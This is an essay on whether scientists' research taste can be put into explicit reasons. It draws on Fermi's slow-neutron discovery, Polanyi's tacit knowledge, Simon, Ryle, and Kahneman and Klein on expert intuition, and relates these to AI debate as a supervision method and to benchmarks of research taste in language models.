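# Can Research Taste Be Made Legible Through Explicit Argument?

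## Research taste, tacit knowledge and the judge in a debate

Research taste is the judgment of which research problems, directions and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows how they will turn out. Experienced scientists usually have more of it than beginners, but many find it hard to explain. This matters for some plans for supervising very capable AI systems, in which the systems make their case and a person who knows less than they do decides who is right. Such a plan can help choose a research direction only if researchers can make their taste legible, which means giving reasons that someone else can examine and weigh.

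The physicist Enrico Fermi made a choice of this kind in October 1934. His group in Rome was trying to make one element after another radioactive by bombarding it with neutrons, the uncharged particles of the atomic nucleus, and the results made no sense. Silver became more radioactive on certain wooden tables than on the usual marble one. To investigate, the group planned to put a piece of lead between the neutron source and the silver. Fermi took great trouble to have the lead machined precisely, which was not his habit, and then kept finding excuses not to put it in place. Finally he decided to use paraffin instead, and picked up the nearest odd piece. Almost twenty years later, he told the astrophysicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar that there had been "no conscious, prior, reasoning", according to the account De Gregorio quotes in *Chance and Necessity in Fermi's Discovery*.

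The paraffin made the silver more radioactive. Neutrons slow down when they bounce off the hydrogen in paraffin, and slow neutrons turned out to be better than fast ones at setting off nuclear reactions. Fermi thought this was his most important discovery, and the citation for his 1938 Nobel Prize, which *Slow neutrons in Palermo* (2025) reproduces, mentions it.

### Strategic and tactical taste

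Fermi had already been working on neutrons since March and was deciding what to put in front of them next. In *TastyBench* (2025), an early attempt to measure research taste in language models, Parv Mahajan and colleagues separate strategic taste, or picking which mountain to climb, from tactical taste, or choosing how to climb it. They count selecting problems and noticing which anomalies deserve a closer look as strategic, and designing experiments and interpreting ambiguous results as tactical. So Fermi's decision to chase the puzzle of the wooden tables was strategic and his preference for paraffin over lead was tactical, though in a working laboratory the two kinds of decision can be minutes apart.

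Definitions of taste differ in how much of this they include. Mahajan and colleagues follow the interpretability researchers Chris Olah and Neel Nanda in including any open-ended project decision with no obvious way to find the right answer. On this view, taste is partly gut feeling (this looks promising, that looks like a rabbit hole) and partly knowledge of the field, which a researcher can use to explain or overrule the feeling. The gut feeling develops slowly, through exposure to many projects and their outcomes, while the knowledge is much easier to get from papers and colleagues. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also includes the choice of what to read.

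In all these definitions, the decision comes before the evidence. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) formalizes this for a project with history h, two candidate next steps c₁ and c₂, and a measure U of how well the later work goes. Good taste means picking the step with the higher expected outcome, E[U | h, c], before any results are in. The definition relies on the expected outcome because one good result proves little about the judgment behind it. Fermi's success with a lump of wax in October 1934, for example, could have come from excellent taste or from luck.

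Tactical choices can be judged sooner, which makes tactical taste easier to measure. An experiment can produce results in hours or days, while it may take months or years to tell whether a problem was a wise choice. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), AI models proposed experiments on eight machine-learning problems, and the same separate AI agent wrote and ran the code every time. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single graphics processor. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with that computing time as the best human expert on each problem (95 percent interval: 1.15 to 4.37). The tasks were designed to be easy to check and to give quick feedback.

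Language models have done less well at choosing between whole proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model was right 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. This result isn't directly comparable with Jaffe and Sherburn's, because *TASTE* measured agreement with people's preferences, whereas Jaffe and Sherburn could look at how the experiments came out.

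The weakness is also not purely strategic. Zhong and colleagues compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what human research communities went on to publish. The models chose the same tasks and methods as the humans but rarely the same concrete approaches, and on matching ideas they reached only 18 percent of the human level. Expert reviewers, who did not know which texts came from an AI, gave the lowest marks to the proposals whose ideas no human paper shared, though a proposal can differ from everyone else's and still be good.

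None of these scores depends on a model giving reasons for its choices. A model does well in *TasteVal* if its experiments work, and in *The Tasteful Agent* it only returns a choice. A system could come top in both and be as unable as Fermi to explain its choices.

### What researchers say about their own taste

Researchers do give each other some explicit advice about taste. The best-known example is *You and Your Research* (Hamming, 1986), a talk by the mathematician Richard Hamming, who had retired from Bell Labs, on why so few scientists make significant contributions. He tells scientists to ask themselves what the important problems in their field are and why they are not working on them. He counts a problem as important only if someone has a reasonable way to attack it, which rules out time travel even though its consequences would be enormous. Applying this rule still requires judging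 whether an attack is reasonable, and that judgment is a large part of what people mean by taste.

Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, defines taste more narrowly in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), as roughly the ability to choose good problems. In the interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, he contrasts taste with technique and says taste is probably harder to develop. His explanation is that testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher learns only a few times a year whether a choice was good. Most of his exercises provide faster but worse feedback. In one, a student lists research ideas, a mentor rates each from 1 to 10, and the two discuss the ideas they still disagree about after some thought.

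A rating of 4 doesn't include the reasons for it. With enough ratings, a student might learn to predict the mentor's numbers without either of them putting the pattern into words, which is how apprentices learn much of any craft. The student and mentor could give reasons in the discussion afterwards, but only for the ratings they disagree on.

Another of Olah's exercises is to interview researchers about why they work on the problems they do and how they pick them, which assumes that they can say something useful about it. Preetum Nakkiran, one of several people whose replies Olah collected, endorses the exercise and remarks that researchers' "big picture" goals almost never appear in their papers. Some of what seems impossible to put into words may therefore just have been left out of published work.

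Other replies offer tests that a beginner could apply immediately. Boaz Barak looks for a problem that isolates the main obstacle, even if solving it won't sound impressive. Rachel Prudden imagines that another group has already published the paper and asks whether she would be excited to read it. Her test is an odd mixture, because the instruction is clear but the answer is a feeling.

Christian Szegedy writes that most of his research mistakes came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected, and that most of his best work began as ideas that everybody called useless or uninteresting. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since researchers whose mentors were right to discourage them have fewer successes to write about. Szegedy's experience is a reminder that clearly stated reasons can still lead to the wrong choice.

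What these authors leave to practice is called tacit knowledge, a term from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. It is knowledge that a person uses but does not, or cannot, put into words. For example, most people can pick a friend's face out of a crowd but could not tell a stranger how to do it.

### What reaches the judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor could not settle alone. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, taking turns to make short statements up to a limit. A judge, who may be a human or a weaker AI model, then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one debater can win, so each has a motive to expose the other's mistakes. The hope is that a judge who could never have found the right answer can still tell which case withstands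 criticism.

The judge in a debate can weigh only what the debaters put forward. In Irving and colleagues' first experiment, the judge was a simple image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy was 59.4 percent without a debate and 88.9 percent when two competing agents chose which pixels to reveal. A few well-chosen facts can therefore help a judge a great deal, but in this experiment the agents could show any part of the image that mattered. An expert may prefer one project to another because of a reaction developed over years of practice. If no one can put into words what prompts that reaction, a debater cannot show it to the judge.

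Some evidence suggests that human judges can use the arguments they hear in a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries led people to correct their answers, and the less confident people gained the most. For weaker language models, the effects ranged from significant improvement to a loss of accuracy. But an experimenter can check answers about past discoveries, while a judge comparing two projects that nobody has carried out has no result to check against and must rely on the reasons given.

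If the choice between lead and paraffin had been debated in Rome the day before the experiment, the advocate of lead could have argued that the plan was systematic, that everyone understood what the lead was for, and that the piece was already machined. The advocate of paraffin, if limited to what Fermi later remembered thinking, could have said only that he wanted paraffin. A sensible judge would have picked lead. The danger for research debates is that the case that is easier to put into words wins, whether or not it is better.

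### Three questions about legibility

De Gregorio, a historian of physics, reviewed what physicists had published by the end of 1933 and found a good deal of support for trying paraffin. Frédéric Joliot and Irène Curie had reported that paraffin absorbs neutrons far better than the same mass of lead. James Chadwick, who discovered the neutron, had found that slower neutrons are more likely to collide with hydrogen nuclei, roughly in inverse proportion to the square of their speed. Fermi knew Chadwick's formula, having discussed it at a conference in Brussels in October 1933, a year before the experiment. De Gregorio suspects that this knowledge influenced Fermi unconsciously and led to his sudden wish for paraffin.

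A better-read advocate could therefore have made a decent but limited case. The published results gave reasons to expect that paraffin would affect neutrons more than lead would, but not that the silver would become more radioactive. They concerned neutrons bouncing off nuclei, and the group still believed that fast neutrons were better at causing reactions. Fermi knew of these results, but that does not prove they led him to try paraffin.

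So whether Fermi's taste was legible depends on which of three things one is asking:

1. Can the expert say what the judgment rests on?
2. Can someone else find it out?
3. Does a listener who is told judge better?

The same three questions apply to every case that follows, and answering yes to one doesn't settle the other two. Suppose a supervisor prefers one of a student's two plans and truthfully explains that the other plan's measurements would be too noisy. A colleague could not have inferred that reason from her past decisions, because she has made only a handful. The student is no better at judging the next pair of plans, because he can't tell how much noise is too much.

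A researcher may have no idea why she prefers one project to another, while a colleague with a long record of her choices notices that she turns down anything that won't give a first result by summer. That pattern might be useless to a student in another laboratory with different equipment. Or she may tell the student always to take the simpler apparatus, even though that rule played no part in her decision and no study of her choices would reveal it. If he follows the rule and chooses better from then on, he has learned something from her without learning how she judges.

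A made-up rule is harmless if it works, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to know what an expert's judgment really rests on, since people readily supply reasons afterwards. Fermi's case may include such a reason. In her 1954 biography of her husband, Laura Fermi writes that a plate of lead raised the activity slightly and that, because lead is heavy, he said "Let's try a light one next". Any judge could follow that reasoning, but her account contradicts Fermi's own, in which he never put the lead in.

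De Gregorio, in *A Historical Note About How the Property Was Discovered*, checked the participants' memories against the laboratory's papers. Six accounts, including Laura Fermi's, put the discovery on 22 October. The notebook dates the paraffin measurements to 20 October, and other records show that samples were under water in front of a neutron source that evening. De Gregorio thinks the wrong date may have started with the biography and spread to the other accounts. A mistaken reason for a research decision could spread in the same way.

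Fermi's version has its own weakness. He told the paraffin story after Chandrasekhar described a theory that mathematical ideas ripen in the unconscious and then arrive all at once, and asked whether physics was similar. That question may have shaped Fermi's answer, which Chandrasekhar wrote down from memory.

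## Polanyi's theory of adsorption and his account of tacit knowledge

In 1914, long before he wrote about tacit knowledge, Polanyi published a theory of adsorption, the process by which gas collects on the surface of a solid such as charcoal. He was then a young Hungarian physician interested in physical chemistry. Leading scientists in Germany later told him, with good reason, that the theory could not be right. He told the story in *The Potential Theory of Adsorption* (1963). By then he believed that physics had vindicated him, but he defended the scientific community for rejecting the theory.

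### The theory and the objections to it

Polanyi supposed that a solid attracts the gas around it much as the earth attracts its atmosphere. The attraction is strongest at the surface, so the gas gets denser closer to it, and where the gas is dense enough it condenses into a liquid layer that may be many molecules thick. He assumed that the attraction at any point depends only on the point's position, not on temperature or on any other molecules between that point and the surface.

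These assumptions lead to a prediction. Suppose the gas has pressure p far from the surface and would normally condense at a higher pressure p₀. Compressing one mole of it from p to p₀ takes work equal to RT ln(p₀/p), where R is the gas constant and T the absolute temperature. At the outer edge of the liquid layer the attraction, which Polanyi called the adsorption potential ε, supplies just this much work:

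ε = RT ln(p₀/p)

The amount of gas on the solid gives the volume of the layer, φ. Each measurement therefore supplies one point on a curve of ε against φ, and the curve should be the same at every temperature. A chemist who has measured how much gas a piece of charcoal takes up at one temperature can predict how much it will take up at another. Measurements on charcoal agreed with these predictions quite well.

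When Polanyi worked out his theory, he had not heard of the rival theory of the American chemist Irving Langmuir. Langmuir pictured the surface as a set of sites, each able to hold one molecule by short-range forces like those in a chemical bond. At pressure p, the fraction of occupied sites is Kp/(1 + Kp), where K measures how strongly the sites hold the gas. The fraction approaches 1 as the pressure rises, and the layer never gets thicker than one molecule.

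Langmuir's theory fit the physics of the time much better. Physicists had come to think of the forces between atoms as electrical, and the first layer of molecules should have screened later layers from any electrical force they knew the surface could exert. Polanyi could not name a force that behaved as his theory required.

After moving to Germany, Polanyi defended the theory in Berlin before the chemist Fritz Haber and Albert Einstein, who had earlier helped him begin an academic career. Both concluded that he had disregarded what science had established about the structure of matter. Polanyi later wrote that his career barely survived the occasion.

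In 1930 the physicist Fritz London identified the missing force. He used quantum mechanics to show that even neutral atoms attract each other, because the constant small shifts of charge in one atom are correlated with those in its neighbours. These attractions roughly add up, and molecules in between screen them only slightly. London and Polanyi applied the result to adsorption in a joint paper that year, but other chemists were slow to take an interest.

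Neither side won the dispute outright. Chemists still use theories derived from Polanyi's for gases that fill the fine pores of carbon, and Langmuir's equation for molecules that bond to a surface in a single layer. Polanyi overstated his case when he told the chemist Erika Cremer that his own theory was "absolutely right" and Langmuir's wrong.

Haber and Einstein had reasons that anyone with the training could examine, and a sensible judge in that room would have sided with them. Polanyi could point to the measurements, but he could not explain what held the outer layers in place. He later admitted that he would never have thought of the theory, or worked so hard to verify it, if he had known more about the physics of the day. If he had heard the best argument against the idea early on, he would have abandoned it. This is a single story told by the man it vindicated, so Olah's warning about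 survivorship bias applies here, as it does to the history of neural networks.

### Why Polanyi sided with his critics

In the 1963 article, Polanyi only wants scientists to admit that an orthodoxy disciplines their work and that dissenters take grave risks. He says explicitly that he is not arguing against the existing balance between orthodoxy and dissent. He is criticizing Bertrand Russell, who had written that science triumphed by replacing authority with observation and inference. Polanyi thought this obscured how much science depends on the authority of current scientific opinion, an authority he called both indispensable and a constant danger to progress.

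A case in which orthodox opinion was right makes his reason for accepting the danger clearer. In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) recalls simple experiments that Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published in June 1947. They seemed to show that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire could give it energies of up to a hundred electronvolts, which would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. When Polanyi asked physicists about this, they shrugged. They could find nothing wrong with the experiments, but none of them believed the results or thought the experiments worth repeating, and Polanyi thought they missed nothing by ignoring them.

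Polanyi's critics had a detailed argument against his theory of adsorption, but they were wrong, at least about charcoal. The physicists who dismissed Rayleigh's experiments seem to have been right, although they could not point to a mistake. Someone judging only by the quality of the stated arguments would have rejected Polanyi's theory and perhaps funded a repeat of Rayleigh's experiments. But the physicists could have explained that the energies were far too large to fit anything else they knew about atoms. An outsider would still have little help in deciding how much that reason should count against a careful experiment.

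### Knowing more than we can tell

Polanyi starts *The Tacit Dimension* from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". He had developed the underlying idea in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), which distinguishes two kinds of awareness. A man hammering a nail has focal awareness of the nail, which he attends to, and subsidiary awareness of the feeling of the handle against his palm, which he relies on without attending to it. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966) calls the thing relied on the proximal term and the thing attended to the distal term.

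In Polanyi's view, all tacit knowledge has this from-to structure. We attend from many particulars to the whole they make up, and the whole gives them their meaning. If we turn our full attention to one particular, Polanyi writes, "we destroy its meaning". A pianist who starts thinking about her fingers may lose track of the piece. For a researcher, the whole would be a promising problem, and the particulars might include an odd measurement, a half-remembered talk and the way a similar project went wrong.

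Someone may still be able to name the particulars. Some are easy to attend to separately, as when the pianist looks at her hands. Others we can't feel at all, such as the contractions of the eye muscles that help us judge distance. Jha (1995), in *Michael Polanyi's Integrative Philosophy*, finds two reasons why a clue may resist description. The researcher may not be fully conscious of it, or any description may leave out some of the connections that make it a clue. Patient questioning by someone else might overcome the first difficulty, but the second would remain even after the expert had answered every question.

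Polanyi also accepted that taking a skill apart can improve it. Studying the separate motions tends to paralyse the performer at first, but she may do better than before once she has combined them again through practice. A list of reasons for choosing a problem could therefore help a student, even if reading it is no substitute for practice.

### The argument from the *Meno*

His most direct argument about research concerns an old puzzle. In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Meno asks Socrates how anyone can look for something without knowing what it is. Socrates replies with a story in which the soul has learned everything in earlier lives, so that learning is really remembering. Few people have accepted this, and Polanyi, in *The Tacit Dimension*, thinks the puzzle remained unsolved for over two thousand years. His version can be set out like this:

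1. Someone looking for the solution to a problem either knows what she is looking for or does not.
2. If she knows, there is no problem left to solve.
3. If she does not know, she cannot expect to find anything.
4. If all knowledge could be clearly stated, there would be no third possibility, and nobody could recognise a problem or search for its solution.
5. People do recognise problems, and they make discoveries by solving them.
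6. So people know some things, including important ones, that they cannot tell.

According to Polanyi, researchers begin with an intimation that certain facts belong together, though they cannot yet say how. A problem is good if this intimation is true and original if nobody else can see the possibilities. As the work goes on, researchers use a growing feeling of coherence to decide which way to turn. If he is right, a researcher defending a new direction is in an awkward position, because she can't yet state the most important thing she knows about it.

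Bradie (1974), in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, argues that the puzzle is easy to escape without tacit knowledge. One way is to notice that "knows what she is looking for" can mean knowing what would count as success or knowing which thing would succeed. A chemist who wants a material that carries electricity without resistance at room temperature can state exactly what would count as success, and test any sample, without knowing which material will pass. Step 4 is false if explicit knowledge can be partial in this way.

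That reply deals better with the search for a solution than with the choice of a problem. The chemist can describe a hundred marvellous materials, but the descriptions won't show her which one she can make. Hamming's requirement that a problem have a reasonable attack likewise doesn't show which problems meet it. Polanyi's argument fails as a proof, but the judgment he was trying to explain is real.

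### A less mysterious account of finding problems

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon thought that scientists find their problems by ordinary means. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (1987), he argues that discovery uses the same search processes as chess or medical diagnosis, and that "insight" is just recognition. He gives an example from his own career. As a student in 1935, he studied how Milwaukee divided its recreation money between maintaining playgrounds and paying people to lead activities on them. Economics had taught him that the last dollar spent on each should bring the same return. Nobody in Milwaukee was reasoning that way, and on reflection he couldn't see how they could have, since the two kinds of benefit had no common measure.

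Simon spent 52 years on the question of how people decide when they can't do what economic theory requires. It is easy to explain how the question arose, because the facts contradicted what he expected and he went looking for an explanation. He and Deepak Kulkarni later wrote KEKADA, a program that simulated the research strategy of the biochemist Hans Krebs by reacting to surprises in much the same way.

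Another of his examples fits the theory less well. Simon had read, possibly as early as 1936, that about half of the different words in a book occur exactly once, a sixth of them twice and a twelfth three times. When he finally solved the puzzle in 1954, he worked from these fractions. They match the formula 1/(i(i + 1)), where i is the number of times a word occurs, and he took a formula made of whole numbers as a sign of a process governed by chance. This part of his thinking is fully legible. Of the eighteen or so years before that, he says only that the data were like an itch he needed to scratch now and then.

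Surprise explains how a scientist notices a problem. But scientists are surprised fairly often, usually by something trivial such as a loose cable, and Simon's account doesn't explain why he spent fifty years on one surprise and let the others go. He may have had reasons he never wrote down, and he warns several times that his memory of these events is sketchy.

### Unstated, unstatable and mistaken

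Even if the argument from the *Meno* worked, it would establish less than Polanyi wanted. It concerns what a researcher can state when she first sees the problem. She might be able to say much more a month later or in reply to the right question, and a colleague might be able to say it for her. "Nobody has stated this" is a much weaker claim than "nobody could". The sociologist Harry Collins later divided tacit knowledge into kinds according to what keeps it from being stated.

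Einstein's recollections suggest that he could explain only part of how he reached special relativity. In a letter that Jha quotes, he writes that he came to the theory through the conviction that the electromotive force on a body moving through a magnetic field is nothing other than an electric field. He also names the Fizeau experiment, which measured the speed of light in moving water, and the aberration of starlight. He calls the influence of the Michelson–Morley experiment "rather indirect", although textbooks often present the theory as a response to its failure to detect the earth's motion through the ether. He could list his clues, and a colleague could have checked each of them. But he adds that no logical path leads to a theory, only "groping constructive attempts" controlled by factual knowledge.

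Polanyi and the philosopher of science Adolf Grünbaum argued about this case. Grünbaum asked how Polanyi's account separates a real discovery from a "plausible and cherished but abortive speculation", given that the clues are fallible and impossible to specify. He concluded that Polanyi had described the psychology of proposing ideas but not what makes an idea a discovery.

The objection is serious for anyone who has to choose between projects. Polanyi defines a good problem as one where the researcher's intimation is true, but she can't find out whether it is until the work is done. Until then, a sound intimation and a worthless one may feel exactly alike. Step 6 is also about things people *know*, and a hunch that turns out to be false was never knowledge. Past discoveries show at most that some hunches were right. We need evidence to determine how often hunches are right, and whose.

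Polanyi did offer safeguards. In Jha's reconstruction, a scientist starts from the field's shared tradition, makes a claim meant to hold for everyone, and submits it to other scientists, who judge whether it is plausible. Jha is sympathetic to Polanyi but concedes that Polanyi says little about verification. In the case of adsorption, these safeguards led scientists to the wrong answer for at least some years. Polanyi knew this firsthand and still thought the safeguards were worth keeping.

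### Ryle's regress and the reply to it

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle also argued that explicit reasons have limits. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he attacked the idea that acting intelligently means first consulting a rule and then following it. Polanyi did not see Ryle as an ally, however. In a 1964 lecture, *Commitment to Science*, he put Ryle at the end of a line of philosophers running back to Plato who believed that people stating a fact should be able to give their grounds, an idea closely related to the one Ryle had attacked.

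Ryle's objection is that a person can consult a rule well or badly, since she has to pick one that suits the situation and see how it applies. If doing this intelligently meant consulting a second rule, she would need a third to apply the second, and she would never act. At some point she must be able to act intelligently without consulting a rule first. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is the case.

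Suppose a supervisor tells a student to drop any project whose main risk can't be tested within a month. The student still has to decide which risk is the main one. The supervisor can add a rule for that, but the student then has to apply it to a project that doesn't quite fit. More rules may well help, because each leaves a smaller decision to judgment, but some decision will always remain.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, in *Knowing How* (2001), reject Ryle's conclusion. They deny that using knowledge requires a separate act of consulting it. Someone who knows that turning a doorknob opens the door usually just turns it without first considering that fact, so the regress never starts. In their view, knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing, of some way of riding, that it is a way for oneself to ride. The cyclist has to grasp this fact in a practical manner, since a person could watch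 someone else ride, be told truly "that is a way for you to do it", and still fall off.

If they are right, all of a researcher's taste might consist of knowledge of facts, but those facts could still be hard to explain to a listener. The cyclist knows that *this* is a way to ride, but she can't pass that knowledge on by writing the sentence down. A researcher may likewise know that *this* is what a promising anomaly looks like and be unable to describe it to anyone who hasn't seen a few. The philosophers disagree about what kind of knowledge a skill is, but on either view some skills could be hard to put into words.

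### Learning the standards

Polanyi thought that taste spreads through apprenticeship. He argues in *The Republic of Science* that nobody can explicitly formulate the methods of scientific inquiry, so scientists pass them on as artists do, from master to pupil. A student learns the standards mainly by working beside someone who has them, and only in small part by being told.

He nevertheless described the standards in some detail. A contribution must be plausible in light of current knowledge. It is also judged on its scientific value, which combines accuracy, importance to the wider system of science and the interest of its subject. Physics does well on the first two and biology on the third, because living things are more interesting than inanimate ones. A further criterion is originality, which Polanyi measures by how much a contribution should surprise other scientists. Originality is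 in tension with plausibility because it rewards departing from current beliefs. He adds that a scientist should choose a problem that is neither too easy nor too hard for her, and that the right level is the one that excites her most.

A judge could use this list to organise a comparison of two proposals, but she would still need to know how much surprise makes up for a given amount of implausibility, which Polanyi does not say. He thought that scientists keep their valuations in line by criticising one another. Nobody understands more than a small part of science, but scientists in adjoining fields can judge each other's work, so chains of overlapping competence reach from astronomy to medicine. Authority belongs to the whole network rather than to any one scientist. If the judge in an AI debate knew too little about the subject to check the debaters' valuations against her own, she would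 be worse placed than a scientist in such a chain.

Polanyi took part in an attempt by the Royal Society to put its scientific taste into a list. In the summer of 1945, the committee that distributed government money to British universities asked the Society which scientific subjects deserved more support. Panels of eminent scientists drew up lists of neglected fields. Polanyi served on the chemistry panel and found its results so vague and trivial that he refused to back them. Sir Charles Darwin, the physicist who had proposed the exercise, called the reports "rather disappointing". A year later the Society sent the universities seven main recommendations, including one for a strong school of analytical chemistry. Polanyi was the professor of physical chemistry at Manchester, but nobody there ever mentioned that recommendation to him.

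Polanyi took this as proof that no central authority can improve on scientists' own choices, but his evidence was a single half-hearted exercise that he had opposed from the start. The panels may have produced dull lists because their members had little to gain from good ones, or because eminent chemists don't agree about which parts of chemistry are neglected. He proposed instead that universities appoint the most distinguished scientist they could attract and let that person choose the subject. Manchester had filled its chair of physics this way with Schuster, Rutherford, Bragg and Blackett, who worked in turn on spectroscopy, radioactivity, X-ray crystallography and cosmic rays. The people making the appointments had to be able to recognise a good physicist, but they did not need to know why cosmic rays were a good problem.

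## Kahneman and Klein on when an expert's intuition can be trusted

When Manchester let a distinguished physicist choose the subject, it trusted a scientist's judgment without asking for reasons. That is sensible only if the judgment is good, and psychologists disagreed for decades about how often experts' intuitions are right. Gary Klein had spent much of his career studying professionals whose intuitions worked, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his running experiments in which intuitions failed. They worked together for several years, expecting to disagree, and found that they mostly didn't. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they conclude that trust in an expert's intuition should depend on how predictable her field is and how good a chance she has had to learn its patterns.

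### Fire commanders who thought of one option

Klein's evidence began with firefighters. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about incidents they had found challenging. The interviewers picked out 156 points at which an officer could have done something else. The officers compared two or more options at fewer than 12 percent of these points. At about 80 percent, they recognised a familiar type of situation and knew what to do, usually within a minute. They rarely felt they had made a decision, and the interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives.

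Klein called this a recognition-primed decision, in which the commander considers one plan at a time instead of comparing several. He recognises the kind of fire, and a plausible action comes to mind. He imagines carrying it out in this building, and if it seems to work, he gives the order. If he sees a problem, he changes the plan, and if he can't fix it, he goes on to the next most plausible action.

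One officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire, at the back. The water had less effect than it should have. The house was getting intensely hot, but it was very quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues thought he had reacted to a mismatch between the heat, the noise and the effect of the water, which normally go together.

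Like De Gregorio's explanation of Fermi and the paraffin, this is a plausible inference by someone else. The study also provides little evidence about how good the commanders' decisions were. Klein and colleagues noticed some errors but did not set out to check this. They also did not formally test whether two people would classify the same decision the same way.

One fire in the sample looks more like research than the others. An oil pumping station burned for almost a week, and none of the local firefighters had dealt with anything like it. The officers made more than half of their decisions by weighing options or inventing new ones, usually in a group, and eventually brought in consultants.

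### Formulas that beat clinicians

Kahneman's scepticism goes back to a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a simple statistical formula. The experts, mostly clinical psychologists, predicted things like students' grades or whether a prisoner would reoffend. Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the formula did at least as well in every case.

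In one of these studies, from 1943, college counsellors' predictions of new students' grades were compared with a formula's. The formula used only an aptitude score and the student's high school record. The counsellors also had several other test scores, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. Their predictions were about as accurate as the formula's for women and less accurate for men.

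Grove and Meehl later collected 136 comparisons between experts and formulas. The formula was clearly better in 64, the expert was clearly better in 8, and the two did about equally well in the other 64. In most of the studies, the experts had more information than the formula. The experts' experience made almost no difference to the results.

Kahneman and Klein don't conclude that the experts were fools, because most of these outcomes were very hard to predict and the formulas were often wrong too. When the available clues are weak, a formula has the advantage of using them the same way every time, whereas a person who sees the same case twice may well give two different answers. Even a statistical model of a clinician's own past judgments usually predicts more accurately than the clinician. None of the studies showed clinicians missing a strong clue that the formula had used.

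Kahneman had encountered the problem as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. He felt strongly that he was getting to know each candidate and was convinced he could predict how the man would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were close to worthless, but his sense of understanding each new candidate stayed just as strong. He later named this the illusion of validity.

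### Recognition and its two conditions

Kahneman and Klein both accept Herbert Simon's 1992 definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". The situation provides a cue, the cue gives the expert access to information in memory, and the information provides the answer. By one estimate, a chess master has learned to recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns of pieces, so a good move can come to mind before any calculation.

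If intuition is recognition, the first condition for skilled intuition is a high-validity environment, one where identifiable cues have stable relationships to what happens later. A building that is about to collapse probably gives some sign of it. Public information probably doesn't predict a share's future price, because if it did, traders would already have acted on it. A high-validity environment can still involve a lot of luck. A good poker player loses plenty of hands, but she can learn which bets are favourable.

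The second condition is that the expert has had an adequate opportunity to learn the cues, which takes long practice and quick, unambiguous feedback. A fire commander who has seen only house fires has had no chance to learn how a damaged skyscraper behaves.

Feedback can also teach people the wrong lessons, and the psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments where this happens "wicked." His best example is an early twentieth-century physician who had intuitions about which of his patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked them by feeling the patients' tongues, but he did not wash his hands, so his predictions kept coming true because he was infecting the patients. *Is teaching a wicked game* quotes Hogarth's more general point that a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather, while a physician acts on his diagnosis and so changes the outcome he is supposed to learn from.

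Lab heads are in the physician's position. A professor who believes in a project gives it her best student and most of the money. If it succeeds, she can't easily tell how much the idea contributed. She learns even less from the project she turned down, since usually nobody carries it out.

### Skilled at some things, confident about others

The same person can meet the conditions in one part of her job but not in another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it normal. They draw on a review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who sorted professions by whether studies had found real skill in them. The professions that performed well were livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants, photo interpreters, insurance analysts, physicists and mathematicians. Those that performed poorly were stockbrokers, clinical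 psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argues that earlier researchers reached opposite conclusions about experts largely because they studied different domains.

The lists don't show whether physicists and mathematicians have good research taste. A physicist can be excellent at solving physics problems, where she can check her answers, but no better than anyone else at guessing which problem will matter in ten years. When she sits on a committee that picks grant applicants, her work is close to that of an admissions officer.

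A researcher may not notice that her intuition is less reliable for long-term judgments than for short-term ones. Kahneman's examples are professionals such as financial analysts and psychotherapists, who get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments. Feedback on their long-term failures is late, sparse and ambiguous, so success at short-term judgments can make them overconfident about long-term ones. A researcher whose experiments usually work within a week is in much the same situation when she chooses what to work on for the next five years.

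She also cannot settle the matter by asking herself how sure she is. Kahneman and Klein think that correct and mistaken intuitions feel the same, because confidence often comes from the consistency of the information rather than its quality. Weak evidence can make people very sure if it is repetitive. In a later interview, McKinsey Quarterly's *Strategic decisions*, Kahneman says that people who can build a simple, coherent story will feel confident however poorly it is grounded in reality.

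A listener has the same difficulty. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) gives the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently, perhaps even eloquently, about the stars and human behaviour. Someone who judged expertise by how well a person reasons would have to count the astrologer as an expert.

### Cues that somebody could name

Kahneman and Klein write that valid cues "must be specifiable, at least in principle", even if the expert doesn't know what they are. This bears directly on whether taste can be made legible. A small child can tell a dog from a cat without being able to explain how, but the child relies on differences that somebody else could describe.

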